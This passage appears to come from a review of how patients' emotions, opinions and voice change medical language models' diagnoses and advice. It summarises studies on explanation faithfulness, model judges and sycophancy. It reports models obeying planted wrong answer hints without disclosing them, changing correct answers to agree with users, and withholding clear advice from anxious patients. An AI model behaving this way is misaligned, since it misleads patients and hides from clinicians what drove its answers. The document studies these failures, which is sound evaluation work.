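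An evaluator could fill the gap by adding fear to both cases in each MedEinst pair. The cases would need rewriting first, because the young man's symptoms appear as a list and one of the words for his pain, "heartbreaking", is already emotional.

### Whether the explanation shows what drove the answer

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the weakest of the six dimensions of clinical reasoning in their review, and found only one clinical study that tested it by removing parts of the reasoning. That study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that the models' explanations had used. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

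Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals harmed more predictions than they improved. The researchers report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing the rate of improvement among the few wrong answers with the rate of harm among the many right ones.

Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones). They take this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, as Dutta and colleagues found with compressed models. That would also explain why the answers that varied least across reruns tended to score lower on this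 test of faithfulness.

In one printed example, the concept removed is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model had inferred that does not appear in the case summary. Removing it would have left the question unchanged, so the answer probably changed because of ordinary variation in the model's output. The researchers still count the concept as having driven the original answer.

Both tests also set a demanding standard. A doctor may sincerely cite the father's heart attack as a reason to see the chest patient today, but would make the same decision without it. When several findings support the same decision, removing any one of them may not change it, even if all of them contributed.

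Adding a false clue reveals more. Afolabi and colleagues appended a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. We can't assume the same rates for a frightened tone, because it doesn't state an answer as a hint does. But the results show that something in the prompt can determine the answer without being mentioned in the explanation.

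*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Applied to tone, this would mean that an explanation that doesn't mention the patient's fear may be incomplete but still describe clinical steps that shaped the answer. The omission doesn't show that fear had no effect. Testing that requires comparing the model's answers to versions of the message with and without the fear. The explanation is most useful after this comparison, for guessing which finding the model gave less weight.

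The reasoning a model writes out is worth testing even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because clinicians and patients read it. If the explanation given to a frightened patient leaves out the signs of a heart attack, the patient doesn't learn them from it.

### When a model judges the reasoning

Reading thousands of explanations takes a long time, so many evaluators use model judges. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLEXEVAL*, tested four of them on 142 outputs that physicians had failed. Each judge received the case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis, and still passed a large share of the failures:

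| Judge | Failed outputs that it passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 100% |

In one case, the explanation contained clues to a blockage at the outlet of a baby's stomach, but the final answer placed the blockage further down, in the duodenum. The automated judges gave the response full marks and the physicians gave it zero. The judges seem to have credited reasoning that the answer contradicted, so evaluators should score the explanation and the answer separately.

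These are small or old models, and current ones would probably do much better. The test also contained only failures, so it doesn't show how well the judges recognised good work. But this kind of error matters for tone because replies to frightened patients tend to contain more reassurance, and a judge that rewards fluent, kindly prose could overlook a missing warning. Evaluators can reduce this risk by deleting the reassurance before giving the reply to the judge.

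Raw agreement with clinicians also overstates a judge's quality, because some of that agreement happens by chance. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 33 to 41 percentage points.

### Gentler wording and missing content

A gentler or simpler reply is not a fault in itself, but a test still has to catch any loss of medical content. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores content against a checklist and does not penalise plain language.

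The researchers wrote 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as vaccines and osteoporosis, and varied three features independently: English or Chinese, formal or colloquial register, and high or low health literacy. Health literacy here refers to the wording, and the "low" versions use fewer medical terms and a looser structure. Combining these variations with three ways of opening the question and three framings, such as "I know you are not a doctor, but...", produced 4,320 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered all of them.

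GPT-5.4-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, where higher is worse. The table shows the average change in score for each feature:

| Feature of the question | Over-simplified content | Missing content | Missing next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low health literacy | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Colloquial register | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.039 |
| Chinese | −0.145 | −0.154 | −0.113 |

Replies to low-literacy wording left out some content and practical guidance, while colloquial register made almost no difference. Separating the two is useful because studies that rewrite a case in everyday speech usually change both at once. Two medically trained members of the team checked 230 replies and found no factual mistakes. The effect of low-literacy wording was small, as if about one reply in nine had scored a point worse. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large.

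Some of the loss may be appropriate. One of the original questions is about the "osteoclast activation mechanism" in osteoporosis after the menopause. Someone who asks in plain words why bones get weaker is arguably asking for less detail, but Xu and colleagues score both replies against the same checklist. Leaving out when to see a doctor could harm that person far more than leaving out the name of a cell, so the score for missing next steps is the most worrying of the three, though it also shows the smallest effect.

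The team also prompted the models to adapt their language but keep the medical content the same. This reduced over-simplification by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but slightly increased it for DeepSeek.

The opposite approach is to score only the reply's tone and reading level. Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026), in *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, told Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Gemma 3 27B to answer one patient's question at five levels of emotional sensitivity and three of literacy. The models matched the requested reading level almost perfectly and the emotional level less reliably. The researchers chose a question about improving quality of life so that they could assess communication separately from clinical correctness. A warm, simple reply could therefore have received the highest score even if it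 omitted the most important advice.

A tone test needs separate scores for a reply's wording and its medical content. The reply to the frightened patient with chest tightness can say "your heart may not be getting enough blood when you climb the stairs" instead of "exertional angina" without penalty. It may also begin with reassurance and be half as long. But if the reply to the calm patient says to call an ambulance when the tightness doesn't ease with rest, the reply to the frightened patient must say so too.

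## Emotional language with and without an opinion attached

A patient with a tight chest may write "I'm terrified" and add a belief about the illness ("I'm sure this is a heart attack") or a preference about what happens next ("please don't send me to hospital"). If the model's advice then changes, an evaluator can't tell whether the emotion, the belief or the preference caused the change.

Each of these may reasonably change a different part of the reply:

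| Sentence added to the chest message | What it expresses | What may reasonably change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm terrified." | Emotion | The manner of the reply |
| "I really don't want to go to hospital." | Preference | The choice between medically acceptable options |
| "I'm sure it's only heartburn." | Belief | The explanation, which should deal with the belief |

Emotional language, with or without an opinion attached, should not normally change the diagnosis or how soon a doctor sees the patient. The exceptions arise because fear can be a symptom and a belief may come with evidence, as in "it feels exactly like the heartburn I had last year". But a model that changes its diagnosis just to match an unsupported opinion shows sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want.

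### Emotion alone

Zhao and colleagues ran the cleanest test of emotion alone. The sentences they placed before each question expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise and gave no hint about the answer. To express fear, a student wrote "I'm really worried about this medical situation" before a question on medical ethics, and GPT-4o wrote "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here".

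On MedQA, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed close to the baseline for all six emotions. Stronger wording, up to "I am extremely afraid", produced only a mild downward trend. The paper plots these changes in charts, but it prints exact figures for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which emotion had similarly little effect. These are the accuracies averaged over the six emotions:

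| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence first | Question also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 90.5% |

The added sentence lowered scores by about a quarter of a point on average, while paraphrasing the question lowered them by about three and a half points. Without a neutral paraphrase for comparison, it is unclear how much of the larger drop came from emotion, and some paraphrases may have damaged the arithmetic in the questions. But adding a sentence is a mild edit, and a model that handles it well may still do worse when the whole message is emotional.

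The comparison between the students' sentences and GPT-4o's is also less precise than it looks, because only 219 of the 250 questions had a usable answer key. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would be about ±4 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the averages are near zero because gains and losses cancel out. They trained a small program to choose the best of the six emotions for each question. Across five sets of questions, including MedQA, its choices matched or beat the average result of using one emotion throughout. The program could beat that average only if emotion changed some answers. But they didn't let it choose among six neutral sentences, which might have worked just as well.

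A flip rate would have shown this cancellation directly, but the paper reports only accuracy. It also has no resampling baseline, which a study needs even at temperature zero.

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues counted how many answers changed between right and wrong when they added a sentence about the patient's anxiety and sense of urgency. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 MedQA questions without the answer options. Accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.7%, but 13.6% of the answers changed, so about 7.4% must have gone from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, 13.4% changed and accuracy fell from 19.3% to 18.8%.

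Some of these changes would have happened anyway. The researchers ran every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, but they don't report how often answers to the original questions changed between runs. The closest baseline is another of their edits, which retold the case in the first person without adding emotion. It changed 15.2% of the MedQA answers and 13.1% of the MedXpertQA answers. The anxious sentence changed answers about as often as the switch to first person did, so the 13.6% is weak evidence that GPT-4.1-mini responded to anxiety in particular.

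Besides emotion, the sentence included a belief about how serious the illness is, in the words "believe there is a high sense of urgency." The printed example also changes the wording of the question. Either difference could have changed some answers even if anxiety had no effect.

Li and colleagues instead removed the emotion and other personal features from real patients' messages. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini), Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. All five listed fewer diagnoses for the neutral rewrites than for the originals. A larger share of those diagnoses were plausible, but the lists covered fewer of the likely and dangerous conditions. Removing only the tone changed the lists more than removing only the irrelevant content.

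This suggests that tone may matter more for open lists of diagnoses than for exam answers, but the full rewrites change more than tone. They also ask for the single most likely diagnosis, which is a good reason to list fewer, and the researchers count first-person narration as part of tone.

### Fear of treatment and fear of going without it

An aneurysm is a weak, bulging stretch of artery. When doctors find one in the brain that has not burst, they weigh the risk of rupture against the risk of treatment. They can watch it, close it off with a clip in open surgery, or fill it with fine metal coils through a tube in the artery. The choice is often close, so it is a good case for testing whether the patient's feelings influence it.

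Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used the records of 67 patients with aneurysms at a hospital service in Melbourne. A team of specialists had recommended watching the aneurysm in 49 cases and treating it in 18. The researchers wrote four versions of each case: a clinician's vignette, a neutral account by the patient, and two copies of that account that ended with the patient expressing anxiety, one about having treatment and the other about leaving the aneurysm untreated. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each version five times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

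| Recommendation, out of 67 cases | Clinician's vignette | Patient, neutral | Patient fears treatment | Patient fears no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: treat | 29 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4: no clear advice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: treat | 23 | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: no clear advice | 0 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: treat | 32 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: no clear advice | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

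One anxious patient fears treatment and the other fears going without it. A model that followed their wishes would recommend treatment less often to the first and more often to the second, so the difference between its recommendation rates for the two roughly measures the effect of preference. The difference between the average of those two rates and the rate for the neutral account roughly measures the effect of anxiety itself.

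By this calculation, preference shifted GPT-5.4's recommendations by 3 cases and Claude's by 4 toward what the patient wanted, and shifted Gemini's by 4 in the opposite direction. These small differences are poor evidence that the models simply gave patients what they wanted. Anxiety itself barely changed how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini recommended treatment, but it lowered the number of cases in which Claude did so from 24 to an average of 17.

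Claude mostly withdrew those recommendations without replacing them. When the patient feared treatment, Claude went from recommending treatment to giving no clear advice in 10 cases and never did the reverse (*p* = 0.002). The researchers report *p*-values for seven shifts of this kind, and only this one would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Replacing the clinician's vignette with the neutral patient's account often had a larger effect than adding fear. Gemini's recommendations to treat fell from 32 to 21, and its recommendations of open surgery fell from 17 to 5. GPT-5.4's recommendations of open surgery fell from 17 to 8. If a test had compared only the clinician's vignette with an anxious patient's account, these changes would have looked like effects of anxiety.

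Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety moved the models away from the specialists' decisions more often than towards them. Among cases with a clear recommendation both times, 10 changes ended in agreement with the specialists and 18 did not. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. Random changes would also tend to produce disagreement, because most recommendations agreed with the specialists to begin with. The researchers did not rerun the neutral account to see how many changes to expect by chance.

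It is also unclear whether the models should have kept their original answers. When two options are nearly equal medically, a doctor ought to consider which one the patient dreads. A reply that explains both options to someone who dreads an operation could be good advice, although the researchers describe Claude's reluctance as "algorithmic risk aversion" and a frightened person may well need clearer guidance. Clinicians would have to judge the replies to settle this, because the specialists' original decision shows only which option they chose.

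The manner of the replies differed more than the recommendations did:

| Share of replies | Patient fears treatment | Patient fears no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: opens with empathy | 40% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: gives its advice in the first 50 characters | 30% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: opens with empathy | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4: opens with empathy | 0% | 0% |

The researchers worry most about Gemini's replies to patients who feared leaving the aneurysm alone, because these combined sympathy with the most confident wording. But the difference in confidence is tiny. Multiplying the reported rates by the length of the replies gives about 1.4 confident words per reply, compared with 1.1 when the patient feared treatment. The team didn't measure manner in the replies to the neutral account, so the comparison shows how manner varied with what the patient feared, but not how fear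 itself changed it.

### A stress test that bundles emotion with other changes

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) reports that seven models did uniformly well on clean cases but diverged sharply under "narrative stress", which covers irrelevant detail, everyday wording, emotional language, events told out of order, and patients who contradict their test results. The study also swapped patients' demographic details. The combined finding doesn't isolate the effect of emotion, but the study also tested each change separately on 40 cases, and those results are useful.

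For the emotion test, the team added phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified" and "this has destroyed my life". They then scored how well each model extracted the clinical facts:

Score = (recall × purity) / log₁₀(number of tokens in the reply + 1)

Recall is the share of the true facts that the reply includes, and purity is the share of the reply's claims that are true. With emotional language, GPT-5's score fell by 39% and Qwen3-Max's by 20%, while DeepSeek's rose by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%.

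These changes are hard to interpret because the formula penalises long replies. If a reply to a distressed patient grows from 100 to 300 tokens, its score drops by 19% even when it contains the same facts. GPT-5 may have left out facts, or it may have used more words to comfort the patient. Reporting recall and length separately would have shown which.

The study's flip rates come from other tests, such as the contradiction test, in which a patient might deny drinking while blood results point strongly to alcohol. In that test, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right on the version without the contradiction, compared with 6% for DeepSeek, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15% for Qwen3-Max. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 defers to the patient because it was trained to be agreeable.

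That is plausible, but a denial is a claim about the facts, and it can reasonably make a doctor less certain even if the blood results should carry more weight. The contradiction test therefore concerns conflicting evidence. The emotion test measured fact extraction, so the study doesn't show whether emotional language reversed any model's judgment.

### Adding an opinion

The pilot study by Li and colleagues allows a direct comparison between anxiety and opinion, because it added each of them separately to the same questions. In the printed example of an opinion, the user writes, "I think the answer should not be acute myelogenous leukemia", which is in fact the correct answer. The first two columns below follow from the published totals for GPT-4.1-mini on MedQA:

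| Edit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, no emotion | 8% | 7% | 59.6% |
| Anxiety and urgency | 7% | 6% | 58.7% |
| Opinion against the model's answer | 21% | 10% | 49.2% |

Adding the opinion changed more than twice as many answers as adding the anxious sentence, and most of those changes made the answers worse. This effect was much clearer than any the study found for tone.

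The drop in overall accuracy understates how readily the model changed its answers to agree with the user. Li and colleagues chose each opinion to contradict the model's original answer, so an opinion like the printed one was correct whenever the model had been wrong. Some answers may have improved because the user was correct, and these gains partly offset the losses.

Accuracy rose to 76.4% after a different wording, "I think the answer should be Cirrhosis, do you agree?" The suggestion always differed from the model's first answer, so it may sometimes have been right when that answer was wrong. Asking for agreement may also have made the model reconsider. Either way, accuracy after an opinion depends on how often the opinion is right, so a sycophantic model will score well if the evaluator supplies correct opinions.

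*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) varied how confidently the prompt expressed a wrong opinion. The definitive version began "Other physicians ruled out", followed by the correct answer. The hedged version began "Other physicians considered that the answer might not be". The prompts also varied in whether they described those physicians as experienced, and in whether they told the model to act as a medical assistant or a medical expert.

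The team tested eight models on MedQA's 1,273 test questions and on Medbullets, a harder set. Confidence had the largest effect of the three features. Definitive opinions caused more errors than hedged ones. On MedQA, opinions from experienced physicians also caused more errors than those from inexperienced ones. GPT-4o was the most susceptible model, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three small open models, all based on Llama 3 8B, changed less and occasionally improved.

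Lim and colleagues say the two versions differ in tone, but they also make different claims. A physician normally needs evidence against a disease to rule it out, but doesn't need any to consider that an answer might be wrong. It makes sense to give the stronger claim more weight, particularly when an experienced physician makes it, but the models were wrong to give it more weight than the evidence in the case. The result shows that the models defer to physicians, but it can't show how they would respond to a confident patient.

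The researchers advise users to hedge opinions that may be wrong. This is sensible, but hedging symptoms is risky. "I think it might be heartburn" leaves the model free to disagree, while "I think my chest might be tight" casts doubt on a fact the model needs. If a test of "uncertain language" mixes the two, their effects could cancel out.

### Opinions over several turns

A patient who has settled on an explanation will usually repeat it. Yun and colleagues tested a mild version of this in their study of positive and negative questions about treatments. In the positive script, which has four fixed turns, the patient asks how effective a treatment is, reports that a friend did well on it, asks for confirmation that it is safe, and thanks the model for recommending it. In the negative script, the patient starts by asking how ineffective the treatment is and ends by thanking the model for advising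 against it. The models had the same trial abstracts in both cases.

| | Same positive question, run twice | Positive and negative questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

The figures show how often two replies reached the same conclusion about the evidence, averaged over eight models. The gap is more than twice as large in the conversations, and it grew from turn to turn for most models, though GPT-5.1 and the 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 seemed to be exceptions.

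The comparison with reruns makes this one of the better-controlled studies of opinion, but it still combines several influences. The later turns repeat the patient's opinion and add a friend's experience and a decision. The patient also follows the script whatever the model replies, so a model that recommended nothing is still thanked for its recommendation, and its polite reply might look like a change of conclusion. A third script with neutral follow-up questions would show how much of the growing gap comes from the patient's opinion.

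*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, by Zuo, Wan and Wang, used GPT-4o-mini to play patients based on the 1,273 MedQA cases. In the standard consultation, the patient described the case fully and without bias. In the other, the patient stubbornly believed in one of the wrong answers, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds, the model under test chose one of the four answers.

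| Model | Standard patient | Patient committed to a wrong answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | −19.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | −25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | −39.0 |

These are very large losses, though all six models are old. With the committed patient, 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors matched the patient's preferred answer, so it gave the patient's diagnosis in about 61% of all cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest share of matching errors, at 47%.

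Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with 33%, the share expected if a model chose among the three wrong answers at random. That baseline is probably too low, because they gave the patient the wrong answer that GPT-4o-mini rated most plausible and misleading, and models might often choose such an answer without any encouragement. A fairer baseline would be the share of errors in the standard consultations that matched this same answer. The answer's plausibility alone can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's 47% may reflect little sycophancy.

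The patient's belief also came with a distorted account of the illness. A careful doctor might do worse with such a patient too, because the important findings would be harder to notice. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the belief and the selective emphasis.

The conversation itself also seems to have caused part of the drop in scores. A reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 85.1% when it consulted with the committed patients, but between 63.7% and 75.5% when it only read transcripts of other models' consultations with such patients. With the transcripts, it still scored higher than every model that had held the consultations except GPT-4o. Those models may have failed to ask about facts that the patient played down, or may have already endorsed the wrong diagnosis in the transcript.

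Instructions helped much less. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patients' biases helped some models and hurt others. Lowering the temperature gave no consistent benefit.

Zuo and colleagues found that stronger models resisted opinions better, while Lim and colleagues found the reverse. In these studies, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more easily influenced than Gemini 1.5 Flash by other physicians' opinions, but much less easily influenced by a patient's. A stronger model may be better at detecting when a patient's theory doesn't fit the facts, but also more likely to accept a physician's opinion. Weaker models also start with fewer correct answers that an opinion could change to wrong ones. Whatever the reason, a ranking of models by sycophancy applies only to the kind of opinion the evaluator tested.

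### When family and friends play the symptoms down

The opinion can also come from people around the patient. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that, in what it calls edge cases, the odds of a shift in the triage advice were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played the symptoms down. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is almost certainly real but its size is very uncertain. If 10% of the edge cases would have shifted anyway, the interval implies that 29% to 80% would shift when someone played down the symptoms. The result doesn't extend to clear-cut cases, and the paper found no significant effect of the patient's race, sex or barriers to care.

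OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, Pulse Today reported. This is a fair objection to the overall error rates, which may depend on the answer format. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between conditions, because the format was the same whether or not anyone minimised the symptoms. However, a restrictive format could make such minimising affect the tool's answers more than it would in an ordinary conversation.

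A friend's reassurance can give some information, for instance if the friend has seen the patient recover from the same symptoms before. A remark like "My husband says I'm overreacting" gives very little. An evaluator should use opinions like the husband's and have clinicians confirm that including them doesn't change the right advice.

### Telling sycophancy from sensitivity to tone

Emotional messages often contain opinions that an evaluator didn't intend to test. A patient who writes "I'm terrified I'm having a heart attack" suggests a diagnosis, and one who writes "please tell me it's nothing" asks for a particular answer. If a model sends the first to hospital and tells the second to rest at home, its response to fear may look erratic when it has only agreed with both patients. Conversely, a model that always becomes more cautious with frightened people may appear to be agreeing with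 their worst suspicions.

None of these studies varied feeling and belief independently in the same cases. An evaluator could do so with four versions of the chest message in which the tightness eases after five minutes, so that the right advice is to see a doctor the same day. The table shows how often three invented models wrongly advise an ambulance:

| | Calm, no opinion | Frightened, no opinion | Calm, "I think it's a heart attack" | Frightened, "I think it's a heart attack" |
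|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Model E | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Model F | 10% | 10% | 15% | 50% |

An ordinary prompt pair would compare only the first and last columns, where all three models look the same. The middle columns show that Model D reacts to fear and Model E to the opinion. Model F seldom defers to a calm patient but often defers to a frightened one. Training a model to sound warm might make it less likely to contradict someone who is upset, so any model trained this way is worth testing for Model F's pattern.

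The test should also include the opposite opinion, such as "I think it's heartburn". This would make a sycophantic model less likely to recommend an ambulance, but it would not affect a model that reacts only to fear. Half of the opinions across the test should be correct, so that a model gains no advantage by always agreeing with the patient.

The words "heart attack" alone might also influence a model. To check this, the evaluator can add a version that mentions the illness without suggesting that the patient has it, such as "there was a poster about heart attacks at the bus stop". The calm versions need neutral sentences of the same length, and all versions still need the usual reruns and paraphrases.

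Preferences need a separate comparison, because a model may be right to respond to them. Before the test, clinicians should decide which options are acceptable for each case. If the tightness eases with rest, the model could reasonably respond to "I don't want to go to hospital" by suggesting a same-day appointment with a family doctor instead of a visit to a hospital clinic. If the tightness has lasted an hour, the model should still tell the patient to call an ambulance, though it can acknowledge that they didn't want to hear this.

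## When the whole case is told in the patient's own voice

A patient's voice includes the choice of words, the order of events and the details the patient thinks worth mentioning, as well as any feelings or opinions. Singh and colleagues changed all of these together. They gave twelve open models the 1,000 exam cases they had retold in three voices (clinical, full of money worries, and cultural). The models had 3 to 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each retelling, the model picked one of four answers.

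All twelve models were most accurate with the clinical voice. On average, they answered 63.5% of cases correctly with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the voice expressing money worries and 53.1% with the cultural voice. The two patient voices led to an average of 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice. The table shows six of the models. The gap is accuracy with the clinical voice minus average accuracy with the two patient voices.

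| Model | Clinical | Money worries | Cultural | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.8% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 14.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 66.7% | 55.4% | 51.4% | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 61.8% | 57.8% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 59.0% | 7.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 75.2% | 65.3% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% | 9.6 |

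Larger models tended to be more accurate, but the researchers detected no link between a model's size and how much accuracy it lost in the patient voices. The correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.5, so twelve models are too few to rule out a link. Measuring the loss in percentage points also makes weak models look more robust, because they have fewer right answers to lose. Mistral 7B lost the fewest points of the twelve, yet it lost 23% of its lead over random guessing, the same share as Mistral Small 24B. MedGemma 4B had the second-largest loss in points despite its medical training.

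The answers changed far more often than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Kappa between answers to the clinical version and to a patient version averaged 0.57. With four options, that means roughly a third of the answers changed. Alkaeed and colleagues found that a neutral rewording changed 7% to 17% of answers in small open models. A full retelling seems to change about twice that share or more, which is unsurprising because it replaces nearly every sentence.

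### The man who saw no phantoms

The shopkeeper with frontotemporal dementia, whose retellings an earlier section compared fact by fact, is the researchers' main example. These are the answers of eleven of the models:

| | Frontotemporal dementia (correct) | Lewy body dementia | Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical voice | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Money worries | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Cultural voice | 2 | 8 | 1 |

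In the clinical version the man "denies" hallucinations, while in the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Visual hallucinations are typical of Lewy body dementia, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a figure of speech for a symptom. A small model could easily make this mistake, since the sentence mentions phantoms and spirits and only the word "not" shows that he doesn't see them.

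But the man with money worries doesn't use the phantom metaphor. He says he "ain't seeing things", and his account ends with the whole original exam text, which rules out hallucinations in ordinary medical language. The models still split 2, 8 and 1, as they did for the cultural voice. The metaphor can't explain that split, so it may not explain much of the cultural result either. Both versions also make the patient unusually self-aware, which may matter more. Replacing the sentence about phantoms with "I have no hallucinations" and rerunning the models would show how much the metaphor mattered.

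### Rival explanations for the gap

The patient retellings differ from the clinical ones in much more than voice, so the researchers recalculated the gap on subsets of the questions:

| Possible cause | Questions used | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None tested | All 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Added details | 344 in which neither patient version adds more than one relevant detail | 9.4 |
| Length | Half with shorter retellings | 9.4 |
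| Length | Half with longer retellings | 9.8 |
| Missing age | 299 in which both patient versions give the age in figures | 8.5 |
| Added details and missing age | 106 that meet both conditions | 6.5 |
| Missing facts | 84 in which the version with money worries contains the original word for word | 6.8 |
| Memorised questions | 139 from MedQA's test set | 9.0 |
| Memorised questions | 861 from MedQA's training set | 9.7 |

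The comparison of lengths is limited because the patient versions are on average more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so even the shorter half consists mostly of long texts. The result suggests that a very long story does no more harm than a fairly long one, but it is little evidence of whether a 120-word story would do any harm.

Counting added details has a similar limit. The gap doesn't grow with the number of relevant additions, whichever of the three judge models counts them. But a count treats all details alike, and one that suggests a wrong answer can mislead a model more than five that don't suggest any answer. There were also too few patient versions without additions to test separately.

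Missing ages explain a small part of the gap, which shrinks by about one point when both patient versions give the age in figures. On the 106 of those questions that also have few additions, the gap is 6.5 points (95% interval 2.6 to 10.5). That interval excludes zero but includes the full gap of 9.6 points, so it is unclear whether the two conditions together reduced the gap.

Memorisation could produce a gap because a model that had seen the exam question in training would recognise it more easily in the clinical retelling, which is closer to the original wording. The gap is nearly the same for both sets of questions, but both sets are public and a model may have learned from either, so the comparison rules out only a large difference between them.

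The most informative versions are the 84 in which the retelling model accidentally pasted the original exam text after its own story. These versions contain every fact in the original, yet accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical voice. Over all questions, the gap for the voice of a patient worried about money was 8.9 points. Lost facts therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the added story seems to interfere even when the tested model has the complete case.

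The baseline is the clinical retelling rather than the original exam question, and some clinical retellings make the case easier. The shopkeeper's, for example, adds textbook terms for his disease. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the clinical voice helps the models, rather than because the patient voices hurt them, and this applies to the 84 pasted cases too. None of these tests addresses that possibility, but running the models on the unedited exam questions would separate the two effects.

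Singh and colleagues don't attribute the gap to register alone, because the voices also differ in sampling temperature and grammatical person. The change of person may have little effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues put exam cases into the first person, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 59.6%, although that edit kept most of the clinical vocabulary. Measuring the effect of temperature would require a missing control, a neutral paraphrase generated at the same temperature.

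### The same cases in a second study

In August 2026 Choudhury and Saha published results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 300 of the same cases, which provide a check on the larger study's measurements. Averaged over the three voices, Qwen2.5 7B scored 56.3% in their study and 55.8% in the larger one, although Choudhury and Saha used a compressed copy of the model and a different prompt. Their study can't confirm that patients' voices cause errors in general, because it used the same retellings, with all their flaws.

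The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more stable. Choudhury and Saha conclude that they are. Accuracy rose from 38.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48.8% at 3 billion and 56.3% at 7 billion. Their figures also imply that when a model answered a case correctly in at least one voice, it failed in another voice 65% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 61% at 3 billion and 44% at 7 billion.

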